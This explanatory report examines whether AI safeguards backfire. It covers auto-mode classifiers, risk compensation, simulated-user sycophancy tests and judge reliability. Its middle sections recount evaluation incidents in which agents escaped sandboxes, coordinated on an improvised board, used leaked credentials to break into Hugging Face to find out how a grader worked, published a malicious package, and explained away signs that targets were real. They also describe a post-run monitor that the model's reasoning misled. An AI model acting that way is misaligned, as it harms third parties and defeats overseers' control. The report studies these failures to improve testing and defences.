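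In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, decides whether riskier actions can go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders anything the first one flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions from employees' use, the first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

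In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

Few of the 1,053 testers were that careful. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have blocked 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still allowed 11% of these commands.

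Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the system didn't flag.

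When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside their broadest approval rules, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier as well as the prompts. Many users had written these rules for convenience under the old prompts, so auto mode had to undo a workaround that the prompts had encouraged. Anthropic hasn't published the rate of harmful actions among users who had fewer prompts from the start, so it is still unknown how much harm excessive prompting caused.

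### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and put pedestrians in more danger. Later studies have usually found that added risk-taking cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, and some have found no clear sign of added risk-taking. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, reported in 2003 that seat-belt use reduced total traffic deaths, and found no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving.

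The closest test for AI is a two-week study of a browser tool that flags problems in chatbot replies, such as flattery and possible false claims. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) hid the tool's warnings from 45 frequent chatbot users in the first week and showed them in the second. Nearly all participants said the tool made them more aware of potential harms. But they reported less of all five checking habits measured, such as consulting other sources. Only the fall in seeking other viewpoints, from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

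Some participants said they felt more comfortable trusting replies that the tool hadn't flagged. This could be dangerous if the tool misses problems. Similarly, the simulated users warned about sycophancy were most at risk from a chatbot that flattered them only some of the time. But the chat logs didn't show less checking. Participants challenged a flagged reply, or asked for evidence, 8.7% of the time when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also had no separate control group, so changes in what people used the chatbot for could explain the survey results.

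People who do little checking when a safeguard is present may have been no more careful without it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people used a chatbot with and without a panel that flagged sensitive information. They made little effort to protect anything the panel missed, but without the panel, eight of the ten had shown no sign of considering privacy.

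Passing an automated check can also hide a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the checks, even when they felt highly confident. The study didn't include a version without checks, so it can't show whether the checks made people less careful.

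A survey of 203 developers gives little support to risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected. If risk compensation were common, developers with more safeguards should let their agents work more independently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, compared safeguards with the independence that developers gave agents on different tasks. None of the 110 comparisons was significant. Developers who gave agents more independence did tend to approve more actions without close review. The survey collected self-reports at one point in time, so it can't show what happens when someone gains a new safeguard.

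The same survey suggests that telling people about risks may not be enough. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavier users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Careful code review offered little protection either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

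Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the agent's overall direction instead of checking each step. Watching the overall direction becomes harder with several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed.

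Companies can respond to protection in a similar way. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. If safeguards cut the chance of failure by four fifths but the possible damage grew tenfold, expected harm would double. Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show whether expected harm has risen or fallen. It presents the wider access as a deliberate choice, because more capable agents are more useful.

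### Could delaying a failure make it worse?

Three philosophers have extended this concern to AI safety as a whole. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be wrong. Their argument about AI has four premises:

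1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

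The first premise makes a large difference, as a simple invented model shows. Suppose a failure would do one unit of damage in year 1, two in year 2, and so on, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 10%. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure, counting the damage as zero if the dangerous period ends without one.

| Length of dangerous period | Without the measure | With the measure |
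|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 13 years | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| No end | 5.0 | 10.0 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure doubles the expected damage. But if the danger ends after ten years, the measure helps by raising the chance of avoiding any failure from 11% to 35%.

Cappelen and colleagues call the hope of escaping failure "optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety depends on people and institutions that make mistakes. It also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These problems make failure more likely but not certain, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

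A second group of replies, called "holism", is based on the effects of later failures as well as the first. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless, but doubt that AI disasters are so predictable. They also argue that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse.

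That last answer leaves out how often failures happen. If the invented model allows a failure in any year, including after an earlier one, the measure cuts expected total damage over ten years from 11 units to 5.5. Humanity would survive even a failure that killed 10,000 people, so later failures have to count too. The argument is more convincing for a disaster so large that there would be no second one.

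Other holists believe that people will learn from a serious failure, or that AI's benefits will outweigh an eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that institutions may learn too slowly and that predictions of such large benefits are too speculative to rely on.

The third reply, "mitigation", is to limit the damage when failure comes, as a net under the climber does. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is often harder to repair than to cause, and that mitigation can also delay failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber hold on and let her slow her fall if she slipped, so they could be worth providing even if she climbed higher. A sandbox resembles the handles because it limits what a failing agent can reach, but that benefit shrinks if the company gives the agent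 more access outside the sandbox.

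## Can a safety test cause the incident it is meant to prevent?

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. In 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations during several of these tests. Testing is a safeguard, so if the design of the tests helped cause the break-ins, a safeguard helped cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

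### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking. In a statement of 21 July, quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI described models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation". About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

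The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store. On 8 July some of them used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to take over part of its infrastructure and copy private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own test four days later.

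OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the store since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

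Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an improvised message board in the store. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group cheat.

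Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the hacking, but they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a grader would check how they obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Their belief that there was a safeguard against cheating helped turn a simple cheat into an attack on another company.

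OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the AI made mistakes, so their account of the motive is less certain than their evidence that the agents worked together.

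### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs. A later search found a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a flag.

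Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic also hadn't told them which systems were off limits, and it had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software, as a trap for the fictional company. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
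- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. This happened in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically. It broke into an unrelated system while looking for the target, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

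In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning it mostly blamed how the tests had been run. By September it had changed its mind. In a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the flag.

The clearest evidence of this bias comes from Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of system output on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

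### Which features of the tests mattered?

The four-step test requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause, and both companies ran experiments to do this. OpenAI measured how often models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym with and without the instructions and software it puts around its models in its products. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents, changed what they had been told or shown, and counted how often they continued.

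| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product instructions and software restored | OpenAI models | Tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as 100-fold or more |
| A working way to give up without penalty | Anthropic's research model | Gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone |
| A notice on the real site forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Share of reruns that accessed the site fell from 69% to 23% |
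| A firm note from the operator forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Share fell to 0% |
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | No significant change in behaviour |
| A direct statement that the server was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Stopped its original plan every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |

These results suggest that missing safeguards, unclear limits and the lack of a way out all contributed. The role of the false simulation briefing is less clear. It probably mattered, because Mythos 5 stopped its original plan when told plainly that a server was real. But stronger signs of reality made the model much more likely to acknowledge that its target might be real, and it still carried on at about the same rate.

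A clear limit can also become less effective over a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's reminder of which systems were in scope came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Impossible tasks were another likely cause in OpenAI's test. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI had given some agents a far larger reasoning allowance than its customers get, again to measure their full ability.

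The incidents then led to more safeguards, which is the last step of the test. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic later lifted a pause on outside testing of unreleased models and introduced new rules for the testers. Anthropic's new live monitors halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

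OpenAI restricted network access from its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, an AI that reviews transcripts after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation convinced it that nothing was wrong. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

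### Did the tests create the behaviour or reveal it?

One view is that the tests created the behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the environment accidentally misled the model, and the model believed it. The tests also combined conditions that few customers would create. Testers told a model to attack something, removed its safeguards, and in some cases gave it a task it couldn't finish. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the hacking filters in its products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

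The other view is that the tests revealed a disposition that would have shown up after release, possibly with more harm. If the tests alone caused the behavior, different models should behave alike in the same test, but they don't. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5.

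Anthropic also saw this behavior outside hacking exercises, when it gave models programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is also evidence of a disposition. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. An accidental connection can't explain those actions, although the model was again running without its hacking safeguards.

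If the models did have such a disposition, their training may have helped create it. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a good score. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

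Anthropic found no single cause in its own training, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it partly because it expected users to agree. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

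On either view, developers could therefore have caused the break-ins themselves, but the remedies differ. If the tests caused the behaviour, developers mainly need to design and isolate the tests better. If training caused it, a perfectly isolated test would prevent the break-in, but the released model would still have the tendency that led to it.

The evidence suggests that both the test and the model contributed to the behaviour, because changing either one while keeping the other fixed changed what happened. It is still unknown how often ordinary work would provoke the same behaviour.

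To find out, researchers could randomly assign the same model to different versions of a long task in a sealed environment. Some versions would be hacking exercises and others ordinary jobs. Within each group, they would vary whether the task was solvable, whether the limits were clear and whether the product's safeguards were on. If harmful actions almost disappeared in ordinary jobs with clear limits, the test conditions would be the main cause. If they persisted, they would probably have appeared eventually after release.

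Existing experiments mostly change one feature at a time, and many restart a model in the middle of an attack it has already begun. Sealed tests are also limited because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right, and better design can't fully fix that. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings weren't real. Their rates of harmful action in the exercise may therefore overstate how often they would harm systems they believed to be real. Records of the actions that monitors block in everyday use would avoid this problem.

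### When the test adds to the risk

A risk estimate that starts at a model's release would have missed most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that drove the attack, so the estimate would have put that model's risk at zero. Even a model that a company does release can be unusually dangerous during testing, because the developer knows least about it then and has turned off some of its safeguards.

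Incidents that are rare per run can still add up over many runs. Anthropic first identified six such runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. That rate is only a rough guide to future risk, since four of the six involved attacks on the same company and the first search missed an incident. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so relying on victims to complain would have produced an even lower count.

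To judge whether a test is worthwhile, a developer can compare the incidents it causes with those it prevents. If *n* is the number of runs, *q* the average number of real incidents per run, and *B* the number of later incidents that the results help to prevent, the test reduces the total when

*B* > *nq*

In an invented example, a developer makes 100,000 test runs and causes one incident per 20,000 runs, or five in all. The test is worthwhile if its results prevent 20 incidents after release, but not if they prevent only three. If better isolation cut the incident rate to a tenth, the test would cause half an incident on average and be worthwhile in both cases. This comparison assumes that all incidents are equally harmful. *B* is also hard to estimate, as is the number of attacks that refusals prevent.

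A developer also can't apply the rate of attacks in a test directly to a released product. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, and the product's safeguards cut this to 1 in 100,000. A million similar tasks from customers would still lead to about ten attempts, while 10,000 would probably lead to none. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions that provoked harmful actions in its simulated exercise, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use.

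Developers may have to turn off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but they can still reduce the danger by isolating the test network, giving the model a working way to quit, and having a separate system monitor the run and stop it if needed. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

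## Can simulated conversations reveal these loops before release?

A developer who tests only single replies can miss a large difference between two models. Suppose models A and B each have a 5% chance of lapsing into flattery on any turn, except that B's chance rises to 60% right after a lapse. Over 20 turns, A lapses 1.0 times on average and B about 2.1 times, but a single-turn test scores both at 5%. In the loop formula given earlier, B has a gain of 0.55, the difference between its 60% chance after a lapse and its usual 5%.

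Longer conversations help only if the developer measures the right thing. Both models get through all 20 turns without a lapse 36% of the time, and their first lapses come equally early on average, so a test that stops at the first failure can't distinguish them. Counting switches between good and bad replies would even make B look better, with about 1.6 switches per conversation compared with 1.8 for A, because an unbroken run of bad replies involves at most two switches.

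Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, used measures of both kinds in a benchmark called SYCON Bench. "Turn of Flip" is the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold, and "Number of Flip" is how often it reverses itself. They tested 17 models, all now outdated, on 500 five-turn conversations. In debates, a small Qwen2.5 model reversed itself 2.6 times on average and the largest version 0.02 times. But the researchers prepared the user's lines in advance, and in the debates the user repeated the same objection four times. The benchmark can't detect a loop between model and user because the model's replies couldn't change what the user said next.

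### Simulated users who push back

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a language model that plays a stubborn, mistaken user. It answers each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained false assumptions, for instance that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false assumption in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65% by turn 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%. These totals include the 2% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Terra and 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in which the model didn't give the correct answer even before the user objected.

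On another 100 questions, built on stereotypes, Terra gave way in none of the conversations by turn 5 but in 20% by turn 25, so a five-turn test would have found no failures.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with SYCON Bench's fixed script. By turn 5, the model had accepted the false assumption in 20% of conversations, compared with 50% when the simulated user could react. When the user could react but was limited to the script's four strategies, the model accepted it in 33%. Reacting and having more arguments to choose from therefore both seem to have made the pressure more effective.

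These results complicate the earlier finding that a third push rarely works. The simulated users in SPINE had to make a new argument each time, and they kept winning concessions. A person who learned to vary their arguments might have good reason to persist. But the simulated users were stubborn from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's concessions teach people to push.

### Simulated users who grow attached

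Some harms build up through replies that look kind. For example, encouragement that suits most people could push someone in a manic episode towards a reckless plan. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. These users had 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots.

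The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. It was less concerning with users who had the same aims but no vulnerability. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except in xAI's Grok family. Some conversations recovered after getting worse, and a test that stopped at the first bad reply would have missed the recovery.

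In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots reinforce parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. Each simulated user began with something ordinary, such as small talk from Ray, a recently widowed retiree. Over up to 12 turns, the user then treated the chatbot as more human, expressed growing affection, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control version, the same user talked to the chatbot without becoming attached.

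The study covered 800 conversations with eight models that were available in April 2026. A judge model scored replies from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforcing the attachment). When users escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control conversations. The increase ranged from 0.24 points for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. The other two, both Claude models, showed no significant increase.

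But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to keep escalating even when the chatbot discouraged them. So the scores measure how chatbots respond to a user's growing attachment, which is one half of the loop, but not whether the chatbots' replies make that attachment grow. The simulated users in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues were also instructed to provoke failures, so the rise in risk over a conversation came partly from those instructions.

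### Testing the product people use

Developers often test a model through its API, the interface that other software uses, but most people use an app with extra filters and instructions. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University, compared the two for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and tested Meta AI only through its app. An AI attacker spent up to 20 turns trying to obtain harmful material, such as encouragement of self-harm or help with bullying a child. It fully succeeded in 145 of 420 attempts. The success rate ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API to 67% for the Gemini app.

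ChatGPT gave in less often in the app (38% of attempts) than through the API (62%). But the app mostly ran a different model, so the audit doesn't show that the app's safeguards caused the difference.

Steel and colleagues tried each combination of product, language and harmful goal up to three times. In 27% of combinations, the attacker succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Some of this variation came from the attacker, which wrote new messages each time. Even so, passing a single test is weak evidence that a product is safe.

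An overall success rate can also hide changes between versions. When Google replaced one Gemini Flash model with another, the attacker's overall success rate through the API barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But in small samples, successful attacks involving self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those involving cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

Offering a crisis resource did not always mean a product's reply was safe. Products offered one in 49 self-harm conversations but still produced the harmful material in three of them.

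Meta AI's app had one of the lowest success rates, at 5%. It blocked 87% of conversations, typically after a harmless opening message. Steel and colleagues chose not to measure excessive caution because they expect companies to fix products that refuse too often once users leave for competitors. But if those users move to a less safe product, the blocks may cause harm that this audit doesn't count.

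### Turning a safeguard on and off

Researchers can test a safeguard by running the same conversations with and without it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to put accuracy first in this way. A simulated user sent five messages in each of 500 scenarios, adapting them to the model's replies. The researchers scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices.

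The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios with a sycophantic failure fell from 64% to 7%, but the share with a failure to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 42%. For GPT-6 Astra, the first share fell from 27% to 3% and the second rose from 1% to 16%. In a test of sycophancy alone, the instruction would have looked like a clear success.

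A warmer prompt avoided most of this trade-off. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without increasing the other failures. The researchers had adjusted the prompt to suit their own scoring rules, so it might do worse on another test. They also chose scenarios that were hard for one DeepSeek model, so the absolute failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

Colder replies could drive people away or make them hide their feelings, but the simulated user in FIGS always sends all five messages. So the paired runs show a side effect within the conversation, but not its consequences.

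The effects of a safeguard for AI agents can also change once the agent reacts to it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails in which a model forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed action. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and ignore it. In the enforced version, the guardrail blocked actions it judged too risky, and the agent had to propose another. The table shows safety scores out of 100 on digital tasks, and the share of simulated household tasks confirmed to have been completed safely.

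| Model | Digital, no forecasts | Digital, optional | Digital, enforced | Household, no forecasts | Household, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The enforced guardrail raised every model's safety score on digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. With the guardrail, the models also had to process about six times as much text on digital tasks and about three times as much on household tasks.

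Better foresight doesn't fully explain the gains. When the researchers replaced the explanations in Qwen's forecasts with irrelevant text, its digital safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. With reversed forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a task completion score.

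Some agents also treated a favourable forecast as reassurance. In one recorded run, the agent carried out its planned action after a forecast of zero risk, without checking further. This resembles risk compensation in people, but a few recorded runs aren't enough to tell how common it is. Zhao and colleagues also found that forecasts were less reliable for events further in the future, where an agent would most need a warning about delayed harm.

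### How to build a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test, the user reacts to the system and the system reacts in turn. Several of the tests above partly do this, but their designers decided in advance which way the user would go. The user in SPINE never concedes, for example, and the one in CoMPASS keeps escalating. To test for a self-created harm, the chatbot's replies have to be able to make the user better or worse off. One way to build such a test has five steps:

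1. Choose several types of user, including rare and vulnerable ones, and estimate how common each type is. An average can hide harm to a small group, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues where 2% of users were vulnerable.
2. Write rules for how each type reacts to agreement, correction, refusal or a referral. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, for instance, each reply changes the user's belief by a fixed rule.
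3. Carry memory from one session to the next. The chatbot should keep what its real version would remember, and the user should keep any change in belief, trust or attachment.
4. Run each user with and without the safeguard, starting from the same state and opening message, and repeat the pair many times.
5. Measure the user's situation at the end of the run, such as whether they hold a false belief, have sought help or have left.

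In an invented example, a company tells its chatbot to bluntly correct users' false beliefs. Most users accept the corrections, but some vulnerable users stop trusting the chatbot and act on their beliefs without telling it. The company simulates both types of user and scales the results to 10,000 users.

| User type | Number of users | Harmed without the instruction | Harmed with the instruction |
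|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 98 | 49 |
| Vulnerable | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 138 | 149 |

The instruction halves the harm to 98% of users but still increases the total. Simulation makes this pattern easier to find because the company can simulate as many vulnerable users as it needs. About 40 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change from 20% to 50% among vulnerable users, at the usual 5% significance level. A random sample of real users would need about 2,000 people per version to include 40 vulnerable ones, and the company would still have to identify them.

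The reaction rules matter most and are the hardest to get right. Researchers can base some of them on experiments with people. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that agreement made people more willing to return. Where no such evidence exists, researchers should try several plausible rules. If the safeguard helps under one rule and harms under another, the simulation shows which human reaction they need to measure before they can tell whether the safeguard is safe.

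Memory is another weak point in current tests. Singh and colleagues let the simulated user open a message as though days had passed, but the whole exchange took place in one conversation. The McGill audit used fresh accounts so that stored memories wouldn't affect the results. Neither design would catch a chatbot that becomes more agreeable as it learns about a user.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

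The best direct comparison of real and simulated users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers with the same AI agent, across 165 tasks such as booking a flight. They scored similarity to people out of 100, combining measures of behaviour, task success and feedback. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

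The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little uncertainty, and tended to change course rather than complain when the agent made a mistake. This inflated the agent's success rate. They also rated the agent higher than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

Simulators may also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The simulations made the agent look worse than it was on difficult tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't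 correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Conversations about mental health may be easier to imitate on the surface. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges from the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, they judged only 1% to be clearly artificial. But an exchange can read as realistic even if a real person would have left the chat, slept on the problem or called a friend.

Comparing runs with and without a safeguard removes some of this error. If simulated users are slightly too polite in both runs, the difference between the runs may still be about right. It will be wrong if the safeguard's effect depends on a reaction that the simulated users don't have. A simulated user who rarely gets frustrated will make almost any refusal look harmless, while one told to persist for 25 turns will exaggerate the risk from ordinary users. Simulations are therefore better at finding possible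 failures than at estimating how often they happen.

### Can researchers trust the scores?

Two judge models can rank chatbots the same way but give different results on whether escalation makes a chatbot's replies worse. Singh and colleagues had two models score every reply in CoMPASS, and the resulting rankings of the eight chatbots were almost identical. But when the researchers compared each type of escalation with the control conversations, the two sets of scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 cases, and in seven of those the effects went in opposite directions.

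The cause was how the two judges used the scale. The first judge gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies, and the second to only 9%. The second judge's scores for the control conversations were therefore already high, which left less room for an increase. A closed-loop test relies on this kind of before-and-after comparison, so a good match between two judges' rankings isn't enough to validate it.

Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. The clinicians' ratings of individual replies correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge's. Different judges can also make the same mistake. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some safety classifiers treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless, even when the reply contains harmful material. If a developer used such a classifier to score a safeguard that adds polite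 refusals, the score could improve while the content stayed the same.

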